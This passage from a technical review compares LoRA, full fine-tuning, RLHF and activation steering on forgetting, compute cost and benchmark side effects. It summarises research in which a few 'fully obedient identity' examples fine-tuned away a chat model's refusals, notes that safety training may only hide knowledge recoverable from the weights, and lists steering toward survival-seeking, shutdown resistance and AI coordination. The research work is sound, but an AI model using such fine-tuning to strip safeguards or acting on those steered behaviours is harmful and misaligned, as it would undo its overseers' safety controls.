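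**gap + a > 2‖b‖ + ‖E‖**

Here, a is how much ΔV strengthens u₁, b is how much it tilts u₁ towards other directions, and E is its effect among those other directions. Up to a constant factor, the cluster moves by at most (2‖b‖ + ‖E‖)/(gap + a). If a is zero, halving the gap doubles this bound, so an adapter that is harmless in one model can be harmful in another.

To find a threshold for the size of the update, Koubbi and colleagues give each of L layers its own random update of size s. Each layer contributes 1/L of the total movement. Random pushes partly cancel, so together they amount to about √L · s/L, or s/√L. In a model with 36 layers, that is s/6. If s is much smaller than √L, the tokens stay at their old cluster. If s is about √L, they scatter around it, with a mean squared distance per token of roughly

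**Σᵢ κ / (2(λ₁ − λᵢ) + dκ)**

The sum runs over all directions except u₁, λᵢ are the eigenvalues of V, d is the number of dimensions and κ is the noise strength. Directions nearly as strong as u₁ contribute the most. The theorem doesn't apply to still larger updates, though Koubbi and colleagues expect the random part to dominate there. They call this a phase transition, but the result describes how the effect scales with depth and doesn't give developers a numerical limit.

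Random updates also have a smaller combined effect than aligned ones. If the updates in every layer pushed in the same direction, the total would be s instead of s/√L, and adding layers would not reduce it. When the updates are identical in every layer, the second threshold is a depth. A small enough update leaves the tokens near their old clusters for a while, but under certain further conditions they eventually leave. Koubbi and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional example in which one entry of V changes from 1 to 0.99. Such small differences compound. If two quantities start out equal and grow exponentially at rates of 1 and 0.99, the first is about 148 times as large as the second by time 500.

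The theory holds only partly in real models. When Koubbi and colleagues added random low-rank matrices to Qwen 3 0.6B, a small language model, the loss on ordinary text changed little at first and rose sharply once the matrices were large enough. Rank made no difference, as the theory predicts. In real LoRA training, the size of the update still mattered a great deal, but so did the rank. Trained updates lined up with the model's strongest input directions more than random ones would, especially at ranks 8 and 32, so the theory's assumption of randomness fails for the adapters people use.

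To measure the depth threshold, they found the first layer where the adapted model's hidden states differed from the original's by more than 20%. During training, this moved from about layer 28, the last in the model, to about layer 16. The result fits the theory but is a weak test of it, because almost any account would predict that a growing update reaches a fixed limit in earlier and earlier layers.

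### New directions in LoRA weights

The mean-field model suggests that the direction of an update matters as well as its size. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) examines the directions in trained weight matrices using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into components. Each component maps one input direction to one output direction, and its singular value gives its strength.

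An "intruder dimension" is a strong component of the trained matrix whose cosine similarity with every component of the original matrix is below some threshold ε. Matrices trained with LoRA had many intruder dimensions among their ten strongest components, while fully fine-tuned matrices almost never had any. The pattern held for RoBERTa, a small model, when trained on six classification tasks, and for Llama-2-7B when trained on code or maths. At a LoRA rank of 2,048, the maths model had no intruder dimensions and looked much like a fully fine-tuned one.

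The number of intruder dimensions and the amount of forgetting had a rank correlation of 0.97 in RoBERTa models trained at different learning rates, and 0.59 in Llama-2. Neither model showed a significant correlation between intruder dimensions and accuracy on the new task. At high learning rates, the RoBERTa models trained with LoRA had many intruder dimensions and forgot more than the fully fine-tuned model.

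A high learning rate might cause both intruder dimensions and forgetting without one causing the other. Shuttleworth and colleagues therefore changed the intruders directly. In each matrix they rescaled the strongest one after training:

**W_new = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1) · σuvᵀ**

W₀ is the original matrix, ΔW is the LoRA update, and σuvᵀ is the intruder component. Setting λ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. In a Llama-2 model trained on maths, λ = 0.3 undid 33.3% of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by 0.1%. In a RoBERTa model, λ = 0.7 undid 33.2% of the forgetting and left accuracy the same. These are the paper's best examples, but the result is more convincing because shrinking an original component of similar strength, as a control, made forgetting worse.

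About a third of the forgetting in those two models was therefore interference that a small edit could remove without removing the new skill. For LoRA, this is a more useful test than removing the adapter, which would also remove the new skill.

Intruder dimensions accumulate when a developer trains one adapter after another and merges each into the model. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence this way, and performance on the earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. The lowest LoRA ranks did worst. Before each test, they retrained the final classification layer for that task, so the decline came from the features becoming less useful rather than from a mismatch between the features and an old classifier.

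Koubbi and colleagues found that LoRA updates line up with a model's strongest directions, while Shuttleworth and colleagues found that they introduce unfamiliar ones. Both can be true because the first study measured the directions an update responds to, and the second searched among the directions a matrix writes to. An update could respond to a strong existing feature and write something new whenever that feature appears, which would disturb many inputs. Nobody has checked whether the same adapters do both.

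### Attention heads after SFT and reinforcement learning

A circuit is a set of components inside a model that together produce a behaviour. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) compared circuits in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before and after training on science questions. They trained one version with SFT and another with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

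They searched for circuits among the model's 576 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. They took pairs of chemistry questions that differed in one respect, such as the molecule, and blended each head's activations from the two:

**ã_h = (1 − m_h) · a_h + m_h · a′_h**

Here a_h is head h's activation for the original question, a′_h is its activation for the altered one, and m_h is a mask between 0 and 1. They adjusted the masks to make a target answer more likely and penalized every mask to keep the number of switched heads low. The heads whose masks ended up near 1 form the circuit.

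The damage score for a head is its mask in the trained model minus its mask in the original model. A head counts as "vulnerable" if its mask is lower after SFT than after reinforcement learning by more than a set margin.

| Model | Heads in the circuit | Share of the original circuit kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 297 | – |
| After SFT | about 265 | 52% |
| After reinforcement learning | about 296 | about 68% |

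In the runs with the highest scores on the new task, SFT kept 63.5% of the original circuit after one pass through the data and 59.0% after two. Reinforcement learning kept 69.8% after one pass and 72.5% after two. The model learned the new task faster with SFT but forgot more of its earlier abilities. Neither method concentrated its changes in the heads that mattered most to the original model.

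These percentages are hard to interpret because each circuit contains about half of all the heads. A random choice of 265 heads would include 46% of the original circuit, so the SFT circuit overlapped with the original barely more than a random selection would. SFT may have reorganised the model drastically, or the search may be noisy and pick different heads each time. Running the search twice on the unchanged model would help to settle this, but Rojas Nunez and colleagues don't report doing so.

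Rojas Nunez and colleagues also found that the model trained with reinforcement learning forgot less than the SFT model, even though it had moved further from the original in KL divergence. *RL's Razor* had found instead that forgetting increased with KL divergence. However, that paper measured KL divergence on the new task, while Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on the old tasks, and they don't give the values.

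KL divergence can be a misleading measure of harm because it measures how much the probabilities changed, whether or not the change did any harm. Suppose the original model gives the right answer to a two-option question a probability of 60%. One trained model raises this to 95% and another lowers it to 45%. The divergence KL[π₀ ‖ π], the form Rojas Nunez and colleagues used, is 0.56 for the first model and only 0.05 for the second, even though the second is the one that now prefers the wrong answer.

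Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning changes a model's outputs while leaving more of the underlying computation in place. Their evidence is thin. They studied only one model, and they mapped circuits for chemistry questions, which belong to the new task, but not for the older abilities that the model forgot. According to their methods section, reinforcement learning also started from the SFT model, although their chart shows both methods starting from the full original circuit. If the methods section is right, reinforcement learning may have restored heads after SFT displaced them, instead of preserving them.

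### Bringing back what the model seemed to have lost

The most direct way to find out whether an ability survives fine-tuning is to try to recover it. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) first tested refusal. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples designed to give it a new, fully obedient identity, and its safety score on a set of harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. They then trained it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals, and the score rose to about 99%.

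In their main experiment, they invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer, and trained a new language model on statements about 100,000 of them. They then trained it to answer questions about those people (Task 0), and after that about 20,000 people who had not appeared in its training (Task 1). Within the first 150 of 62,500 training steps on Task 1, accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

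Zheng and colleagues tested whether the model still stored the facts by using copies saved throughout training. They retrained each copy for one pass on half of the Task 0 questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy recovered to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps of Task 1 and to 96% for a copy from the end. Because one invented person's birthday gives no clue to another's, the retraining can't have taught the model the answers it was tested on, so it must still have stored them.

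Zheng and colleagues use "spurious forgetting" for cases where a model keeps its knowledge but loses what they call task alignment, the ability to apply that knowledge to a task. The weight changes support this reading. The first 150 steps of training on Task 1 changed the weights in much the same directions as learning Task 0 had, which suggests that those steps undid part of the Task 0 training. Later steps moved the lower layers in very different directions.

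The researchers therefore tried freezing the lower layers while the model learned Task 1. This raised the final accuracy on Task 0 from 11% to 44% without using any old data. Replaying 20% of the old data instead raised it to 77%. Freezing also hurts performance when the new task requires new knowledge. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, freezing the bottom six layers lowered the success rate for a series of edits to the model's facts from 62.5% to 51.5%.

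Palit and colleagues tried to restore old facts without retraining. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a small pretrained language model, and tracked 422 facts from its original training, 87% of which it recalled before fine-tuning. In one run it learned about invented people, whose names reveal nothing about their employers or birthplaces, and in the other it learned which companies make certain real products. After each evaluation step, they removed the strongest single component from the update to every weight matrix in the model's main layers and tested the edited copy.

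| New facts | Training step | Old facts: as trained | Old facts: component removed | New facts: as trained | New facts: component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random component of the same size made no difference to recall of the old facts. The component that hid most of the missing facts made up only about 15% of a typical update's squared size. With the invented people, further training alone had restored some recall by step 400. This never happened with the real products, probably because a product's type helps predict its maker, so the shared shift stays useful for the new task.

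The edit also made the model forget many of its new facts, so it might simply be undoing the training. To test this, Palit and colleagues compared edited and unedited models that recalled the same share of the new facts. In the run on real products, when both recalled 34% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old ones and the unedited model 73%. When both recalled 66% of the new facts, the figures were 79% and 72%. The edit therefore does more than undo the training, but it doesn't preserve both sets of facts in full.

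Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) reached a similar view in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. Working with small synthetic tasks, they used probes and pruning to examine what a model could still do. They conclude that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" that makes them appear changed. Further training on a task that needs a hidden capability revives it within a few gradient steps. They warn that a developer can therefore remove a model's safety wrapper by fine-tuning it on a seemingly unrelated task.

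Palit and colleagues cite work by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) in which a different prompt, without further training, restored abilities that language models had lost in fine-tuning. Rewording a question doesn't change the weights, so if the model then answers correctly, and the prompt doesn't give the answer away, the fine-tuned model must still have had the ability.

### What recovery proves

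Fast relearning is weaker evidence that an ability survived if the examples could teach it from scratch. In the oven example, the weights after training were (2, −1). One more training step, which brings the harmful how-to question back to a score of −0.8, changes them to (1.28, −1.96). The model then refuses that question again and still answers the one about ovens. It also refuses a second harmful question, with the activation (0.8, 0.6), which it was never trained on and would have answered before this step.

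If the oven training had actually erased the weight on harm, leaving (2, 0), the same single step would give (0.8, −1.6), and this model would also refuse both harmful questions. It would learn to refuse as quickly as the other model recovered its refusals, because its inputs would still indicate which requests were harmful.

This objection applies to Zheng and colleagues' ten refusals, because refusing is a general rule that a capable language model might learn from ten examples even if nothing remained of its safety training. A researcher could check this by giving the same ten examples to a comparable model that had never learned to refuse. The objection doesn't apply to the invented biographies, since a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. The biographies are the strongest evidence here that a model can score about 10% on facts it still stores.

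However, that experiment used a model trained from scratch on artificial text, and the result may not fully apply to a skill such as translation, because a skill isn't a list of separate facts. If a model regains some of its French, part of that ability may be newly learned rather than recovered.

A failed attempt at recovery proves less than a successful one, because another prompt, a few more examples or an edit to a different part of the weights might have worked. In the run on invented people, removing one component from each update to OLMo still left recall of the old facts 10 points below its starting level at step 80. The facts still missing may have been erased, or a second component may be blocking their recall. The slower decline in Palit and colleagues' small network looks more like erasure. When the network got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer to the new fact with the most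 similar key twice as often as the answer to a random new fact, as though the new fact were overwriting the old one. This pattern shows how the errors arise but doesn't rule out recovering the old answer.

For most people using a model, an ability they can't reach is no more useful than one the model has lost. A customer who writes to the retailer in French gets a poor answer either way, and can do little except rephrase the question. The retailer may be able to restore hidden French with a short round of training on a few French examples. If the French has been erased, the retailer needs enough French text to teach it again, or a copy of the original model.

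The difference between hiding knowledge and removing it matters most when someone wants a model to lose an ability. A developer who trains a model to stop giving dangerous instructions may only have hidden the underlying knowledge, and a later user with access to the weights might restore it with a handful of examples. A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge can't rule this out. The developer would have to try to recover the knowledge, and even if several attempts fail, someone else's might succeed.

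## The computing costs of each method

Making a simple steering vector takes much less computing than training, as supporters of steering argue. The difference is smaller for steering methods that learn their vectors by gradient descent, and it shrinks further when developers count the computing used for testing and for finding good settings.

This section assumes that the kitchen appliance retailer adapts a model with 8 billion weights (P = 8 × 10⁹), 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. It also assumes that each weight takes 2 bytes when the model is in use, and that any LoRA adapter has rank 16 and covers every weight matrix. A GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI computing, is assumed to complete 400 trillion useful operations a second, which is plausible for Nvidia's H100. Figures without a named source are calculated from these assumptions.

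### Memory for training

Running the model takes 16 GB for its weights. Full fine-tuning takes far more, because the optimiser Adam keeps its own records for every weight. In mixed precision, which combines 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, training typically stores the weight (2 bytes), its gradient (2), a more precise copy of the weight that can register tiny changes (4), and running averages of the gradient and of its square (4 each):

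**2 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 bytes per weight, or 128 GB**

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the retailer would need at least two. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model. Here, it takes eight times as much memory, before counting activations.

With LoRA, the 16 GB of original weights stay frozen and need no gradients or optimiser records. Only the adapter takes 16 bytes per parameter. For Llama-3.1-8B, Thinking Machines Lab counted about 3 million adapter parameters at rank 1 and 0.70 billion at rank 256. At that rate, a rank-16 adapter would have roughly 44 million parameters and need 0.7 GB, for a total of 16.7 GB. LoRA adapters are tiny only at low ranks. At rank 256, which Biderman and colleagues used for most of their best LoRA results, the adapter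 would need about 11 GB, for a total of 27 GB.

Ostermann and colleagues mention QLoRA as a way to reduce memory further. It stores the frozen weights in 4 bits each, which shrinks them to about 4 GB and the total to just under 5 GB. QLoRA converts the weights back to a higher precision before multiplying with them, so it doesn't reduce the number of operations.

Training also has to store activations until it has computed the gradients. Keeping a single activation per layer for a 2,000-token conversation takes about 0.5 GB, and ordinary training keeps many per layer. A developer can keep just one per layer and recompute the others, which takes roughly one more forward pass. LoRA also has to store or recompute activations, since its gradients depend on the inputs to each layer.

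### Why LoRA saves less computing than memory

A forward pass uses each weight once per token, for one multiplication and one addition, which makes about 2P operations. The backward pass costs twice as much. For a layer that computes y = Wx, let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to y. Training then needs two more products:

**gradient for x = Wᵀg**
**gradient for W = gxᵀ**

During the backward pass, each layer computes two matrix products. Earlier layers need the first to compute their own gradients, and the optimiser uses the second to update the layer's weights, W. For a model with P parameters, each product takes about 2P operations per token across all layers. The forward pass takes another 2P, so full fine-tuning takes about 6P, or 48 billion operations per token for a model with 8 billion parameters. LoRA freezes W and can skip the second product, but it still has to send gradients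 back through the frozen layers to reach adapters in earlier layers. It therefore takes about 4P, or 32 billion operations per token, plus a little for the adapters themselves.

LoRA cuts memory by 87% but operations by only a third. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines experiments, reports that LoRA uses about 67% as much compute as full fine-tuning, which matches the ratio of operations, 4P/6P.

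LoRA's saving in operations depends on it learning as much from each token as full fine-tuning does. Thinking Machines Lab found that it did on small and medium-sized instruction datasets, but that it learned less efficiently once the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity. In some experiments, large batches also hurt LoRA's performance more than full fine-tuning's, and a higher rank didn't help. Training on 50% more tokens to compensate would cancel the whole saving in operations, but not the saving in memory.

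If the retailer trained on 10,000 conversations of 500 tokens each, and went through them three times, it would process 15 million tokens. Full fine-tuning would take about 30 GPU-minutes and LoRA about 20. That 10-minute difference matters much less than whether the job fits on one chip.

### The extra models in RLHF

Reinforcement learning needs more memory because it involves several models. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) lists four as the minimum for PPO: the policy being trained, a value model that estimates how much reward an answer will earn, a frozen reward model, and a frozen reference copy of the original policy. If all four have 8 billion weights, the two trained models take 128 GB each and the two frozen ones 16 GB each, for a total of 288 GB. *Efficient RLHF* ran PPO only with LoRA, citing the "extreme cost" of the full version.

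PPO also takes over three times as many operations as supervised fine-tuning if each answer is used for one update. For each token of an answer, generating it with the policy takes 2P operations, processing it with the reference, reward and value models takes 6P, and training the policy and value model on it takes 12P, for a total of 20P.

DPO needs only the model being trained and a frozen reference model. GRPO replaces the value model with the average score of a group of sampled answers, and it also needs no reward model if a program checks the answers.

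| Method | Models in memory | Memory before activations | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1 trained | 128 GB | 6P = 48 billion |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 1 frozen, plus adapter | 16.7 GB | 4P = 32 billion |
| PPO | 2 trained, 2 frozen | 288 GB | 20P = 160 billion |
| DPO | 1 trained, 1 frozen | 144 GB | 8P = 64 billion |
| GRPO with a checker | 1 trained, 1 frozen | 144 GB | 10P = 80 billion |
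| Making a simple steering vector | 1 frozen | 16 GB | 2P = 16 billion |

DPO's reference probabilities don't change during training, so a developer can record them in one pass beforehand and free 16 GB of memory. GRPO doesn't need the reference model when it is run without a KL penalty, as Shenfeld and colleagues ran it. Using a learned reward model instead of a checker adds 16 GB and 2P.

LoRA helps PPO even more than it helps supervised fine-tuning. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so switching off its adapter gives the reference model back. The value model likewise starts as a copy of the reward model. Two sets of frozen weights and two adapters can therefore replace four separate models, using about 33 GB. In practice the saving may be smaller. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) used LoRA to cut the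 PPO stage from eight A100 GPUs to two.

The operation counts also understate how long reinforcement learning takes, because the model has to generate answers during training. A model can process a finished answer all at once, but it generates an answer one token at a time, and the GPU must fetch the model's weights from memory for each token. This leaves much of the GPU's capacity unused unless it generates many answers at once.

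### Post-training compared with pretraining

The original RLHF experiments used little computing compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues measured computing in petaflop/s-days, where one unit is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day. They reported that GPT-3's pretraining took 3,640 units, supervised fine-tuning of the same 175-billion-weight model took 4.9 (0.13% of pretraining), and its RLHF stage took 60 (1.6%). The 6P rule gives nearly the same figure for pretraining, since 6 × 175 billion weights × about 300 billion tokens comes to about 3,650 units.

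Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can require millions of answers. Thinking Machines Lab counted 5.3 million in the training of R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. If the 8-billion-weight model wrote that many answers at 4,000 tokens each, GRPO would take about 20 petaflop/s-days, or seven weeks on one GPU at the assumed rate. The 4,000-token length is a guess, and real reasoning answers could be much shorter or longer.

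The article's experiment on competition mathematics was much smaller, with about 10,000 problems and 32 answers to each. Thinking Machines Lab argues that reinforcement learning needs little adapter capacity because each answer provides only about one bit of information, namely whether it was right. The 320,000 answers would provide about 320,000 bits, while even a rank-1 adapter has 3 million parameters. In those experiments, LoRA at rank 1 learned as well as full fine-tuning. The adapter therefore needs almost no memory in this kind of training, but the model still has to write just as many answers.

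### Making a steering vector

The simplest steering vectors average the difference in activations over N pairs of texts, one showing the desired behaviour (+) and one its opposite (−):

**v = (1/N) · Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)**

Computing a steering vector takes only forward passes. With 1,000 pairs of texts and 500 tokens per text, the model reads a million tokens, which would take about 40 seconds at the assumed rate. The resulting vector has 4,096 numbers and takes up 8 kilobytes, compared with about 88 megabytes for a rank-16 adapter and 16 gigabytes for a fully fine-tuned copy of the model.

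Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of a closely related method, AUSteer, in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*. AUSteer counts how often each number in an activation is higher for the good text in a pair than for the bad one. It then strengthens or weakens at most 100 of the numbers that separate good from bad most consistently. Like averaging, the counting requires no gradients.

| Model | Pairs | Memory | Time to prepare |
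|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 6,700, for seven tasks | 18 GB | 14 min 41 s |
| Llama-3.3-70B, stored in 4 bits | 1,000, for one task | 40 GB | about 15 min |

Both models needed about as much memory as their weights alone require. The larger model took about seven times as long per text, roughly in proportion to its size. Scaling down from Gemma2-9B suggests that an 8-billion-weight model would take about two minutes to process 1,000 pairs. That is slower than the theoretical 40 seconds, probably because the researchers processed one text at a time.

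### Steering methods that need training

A single fixed vector can't adapt to different requests, so several newer methods train a small network to choose a vector for each request. *Learning to Steer* uses a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, which has about 0.8 million parameters when the activations contain 4,096 numbers. The researchers first run the large model to collect activations and steering vectors, then train the small network to predict the vectors from the activations. The large model doesn't need to be in memory during this training, which took 10 to 20 seconds on a 24 GB GPU for a safety task and about a minute for reducing false descriptions of images. A CPU would also have been enough.

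Learning a steering vector by gradient descent through the large model takes much more compute. The vector may have only 4,096 numbers, but training has to calculate how each one affects the final answer. If the vector is added halfway up the model, backpropagation has to run through the upper half of the layers, which brings the total to about 3P operations per token, close to LoRA's 4P. Training also has to store the activations of those layers.

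*FineSteer* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four learned methods on Llama 3-8B, a model of the size assumed here. One of them, BiPO, optimises a vector with an objective similar to DPO's. The other three train smaller components and don't optimise the vector through the model's answers.

| Method | Training time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaSteer | 70 s | 27.5 GB |
| FineSteer | 113 s | 16.2 GB |
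| TruthFlow | 156 s | 17.7 GB |
| BiPO | 8,951 s | spread over four 80 GB GPUs |

BiPO took two and a half hours on four GPUs, 79 times as long as FineSteer. That is about ten GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 20 GPU-minutes for the retailer's LoRA run. The two figures are for different jobs, and a more efficient implementation might shorten BiPO's time considerably. Still, a developer can't assume that a method needs little compute just because it doesn't change the weights.

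### Data, searching and testing

Preparation times leave out data collection, which for RLHF includes having people compare answers. The LoRA experiment that reduced PPO to two GPUs used 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, human preference judgments on another 10,000 instructions, and 20,000 instructions for PPO. At an assumed two minutes each, the preference judgments would take one person over 330 hours, which could easily cost more than the computing.

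Steering also needs data, though usually less. Feng and colleagues found that 300 to 500 pairs worked about as well as 1,000. For questions with known answers, they could make pairs automatically by attaching a right answer and a wrong one to the same question. Politeness has no known right answers, so the retailer would need someone to write polite and rude replies, or to check replies written by another model. Methods that apply steering selectively may also need ordinary requests as examples of when not to steer. Weng and colleagues say AlphaSteer needs 12,000 of these.

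The developer then has to choose where to steer and how strongly. For AUSteer, the best strength ranged from 8 to 100 across tasks and models, and the best number of activations to change ranged from 2 to 100. *Learning to Steer* tested 11 layers on 200 training examples for the safety task, then compared seven strengths, including zero, using another AI model to rate the answers. Ostermann and colleagues note that steering still relies on custom code and manual tuning, which take an engineer's time.

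Feng and colleagues report that this search took about five minutes on an H100 when it used 100 examples of one task. Small searches of this kind reached an average accuracy of 61.0% over five tasks on Llama 2 7B, compared with 61.3% for the full search.

Training also requires a search for good settings, and each attempt takes more computation because trying a new learning rate means another training run, while trying a new steering strength only means having the model answer some questions again. Thinking Machines Lab found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning, so a rate chosen for one doesn't carry over to the other. If the retailer tried five learning rates, full fine-tuning would take two and a half hours of GPU time and LoRA would take an hour and 40 minutes.

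Testing for side effects can take longer than making the steering vector. In the Gemma2-9B experiment, preparing AUSteer took less than 15 minutes, but running the steered model on the 7,091 test questions took nearly 55. Those questions covered only the tasks the researchers were trying to improve, so checking French, Python and refusals would take more time. Repeating a test of this size at five steering strengths would take about four and a half hours. A trained model needs the same checks, though the developer may have fewer versions to compare.

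### Costs while the model is in use

Training is done only once, but steering can slow down every answer. Feng and colleagues timed several methods on all the test questions with Gemma2-9B.

| Method | Total time | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53 min 12 s | – |
| AUSteer | 54 min 41 s | 2.8% |
| SADI | 55 min 5 s | 3.5% |
| ITI | 59 min 29 s | 11.8% |

AUSteer adds about 0.013 seconds to each answer, while a LoRA adapter merged into the weights adds no delay. After roughly 86,000 answers, AUSteer's added delay would use up the GPU time the retailer saved by skipping one LoRA training run. This estimate is rough, partly because the measured delay is only about twice the variation between repeated runs.

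Most of the delay probably comes from the software, because adding 4,096 numbers is trivial compared with 16 billion operations. If the vector is fixed, a developer can avoid the delay by writing the vector into the model as a bias. Methods that choose a vector for each request can't do this, but choosing doesn't have to take long. Weng and colleagues measured 40.43 milliseconds per token for FineSteer, which builds a new vector for each request, and 40.38 for AlphaSteer. They didn't time the model without steering, so these figures don't give the full delay for either method.

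Storage matters more if a company offers many versions of one model. Ten fully fine-tuned copies would fill 160 GB. Ten rank-16 LoRA adapters would add less than 1 GB to the original 16 GB, and ten steering vectors would add about 80 kilobytes. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a single server can hold many LoRA adapters and use them at the same time. The difference in storage between LoRA and steering is too small to affect what hardware the company needs.

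## Capability tests of steered models

Measured losses in steered models on general benchmarks range from undetectable to more than 30 percentage points. The size of the loss depends on the target behaviour, the strength of the steering, and which abilities are tested.

### Building a steering vector

Researchers usually build steering vectors with contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Rimsky and colleagues introduced in 2024, or a similar method. CAA takes pairs of texts that give opposite answers to the same question, records the activations at the answer token in one layer, and averages the differences within pairs.

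Suppose the kitchen appliance retailer wants polite replies, and its model has only two numbers in each activation. The first number rises with politeness and the second with the length of the reply.

| Pair | Polite reply | Rude reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (9, 8) | (5, 6) | (4, 2) |
| 2 | (10, 7) | (5, 3) | (5, 4) |
| 3 | (8, 9) | (5, 6) | (3, 3) |
| Average | | | (4, 3) |

The polite replies happened to be longer, so the vector points partly towards length. Steering with it will make the model wordier as well as more polite, which is a drawback for a retailer that wants brief answers.

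The vector (4, 3) has a length of 5. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) rescales each vector to the average length across all the behaviours studied, so that a given strength α changes the activation by the same amount for each behaviour. If that average is 2.5, the vector becomes (2, 1.5). While the model writes its answer, the developer adds α times this vector to the activation at the chosen layer. An activation of (6, 8) becomes (8, 9.5) at α = 1 and (10, 11) at α = 2. At α = −1 it becomes (4, 6.5), which makes the answer ruder and shorter.

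How big a push this is depends on the size of the activation. Raj therefore also reports

**η = |α| · m / r**

where m is the length of the rescaled vector and r is the average length of an unsteered activation at that layer. If r is 10, then α = 1 is a push of 25% and α = 2 a push of 50%. Papers scale their vectors differently, so a strength of 8 in one paper may be a gentler push than a strength of 2 in another.

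To choose the layer to steer, Raj tested every layer at strengths of 1 and −1, then tested nine layers around the best one at nine strengths from −2 to 2. Steering worked best at layers about 35% to 52% of the way through two Llama models and a Mistral model, and 63% to 70% of the way through a Qwen model.

### MMLU scores at moderate and high strengths

*Painless Activation Steering* offers some of the most favourable evidence for steering and some of the least favourable. Its method automatically builds pairs of texts from questions the model got wrong. If the model answers that London is the capital of France, one text joins the question to "Paris" and the other to "London". Two other versions of the method also use questions the model got right.

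The researchers steered three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 15 behaviour tasks and measured the change in MMLU accuracy. Ten of the tasks test for social bias, with questions such as which of two people is good at maths. The table shows the reported changes in percentage points, averaged over the three versions of the method.

| Steered on | Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama | Llama-3.1-8B |
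|---|---|---|---|
| Ten bias tasks | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Deontology (moral duties) | −9 | −4 | −6 |
| TruthfulQA | −14 | −15 | −11 |
| Sycophancy | −19 | −15 | −29 |

On the bias tasks, the version of steering that learned only from mistakes raised accuracy by about 10 points on average and barely changed MMLU. Steering for deontology lowered MMLU by about 6 points on average, which is not negligible, although the paper describes it that way. On Llama, one version gained 5 points on deontology and lost 11 on MMLU.

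On TruthfulQA, the versions that raised accuracy more also lowered MMLU scores more in all three models. For Llama, the three versions raised accuracy by 13, 16 and 27 points and lowered the MMLU score by 6, 10 and 16. (The sycophancy results can't be compared this way because the printed gains would take accuracy above 100%.) The search for the best strength measured only the target task, so it could choose strengths high enough to damage other abilities.

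Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) also checked general ability in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered six models with vectors for three behaviours, in both directions at a strength of 1.5, and tested them on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. They concluded that scores stayed virtually unchanged, with the largest shift typically below 5 points.

| Model | MMLU: unsteered | MMLU: steered, lowest to highest | TriviaQA: unsteered | TriviaQA: steered, lowest to highest |
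|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 66.6 | 66.5 to 67.1 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 46.1 | 42.9 to 58.4 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 78.2 | 75.0 to 78.4 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7 | 81.1 to 81.4 | 64.2 | 64.2 |
| Llama 7B | 59.6 | 51.1 to 56.0 | 47.0 | 43.3 to 46.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0 | 22.0 | 33.7 | 32.6 to 33.6 |

These results are weaker evidence for steering than the summary suggests. Gemma's MMLU score is below the 25% expected from random guessing, so it had little room to fall. The Qwen models' TriviaQA scores are identical to one decimal place under six different interventions, which would be very unlikely if steering had affected the answers at all. Perhaps the steering wasn't active during that test.

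Llama's MMLU score fell by 3.6 to 8.5 points in both steering directions. Qwen 7B gained up to 12.3 points, but it had started about 20 points behind the smaller Qwen 3B. The unsteered 7B model probably had the knowledge to answer many of the questions but didn't give its answers in the expected form, and steering corrected this. Benchmarks can therefore also overstate how much steering improves a model's knowledge.

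The Qwen 14B and 32B results are more reassuring because those models scored high before steering and lost at most 3.2 points, but the results cover only three behaviours at one steering strength.

### Loss budgets set in advance

A developer who picks the setting with the strongest effect on the target task may damage the model, as happened with TruthfulQA. Raj's study instead fixes the acceptable loss first, then looks for the largest change in behaviour within that limit.

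The study steers four models (Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B) towards and away from seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, accepting correction or shutdown, expressing a desire to survive, preferring short-term rewards, and coordinating with other AI systems. This gives 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction.

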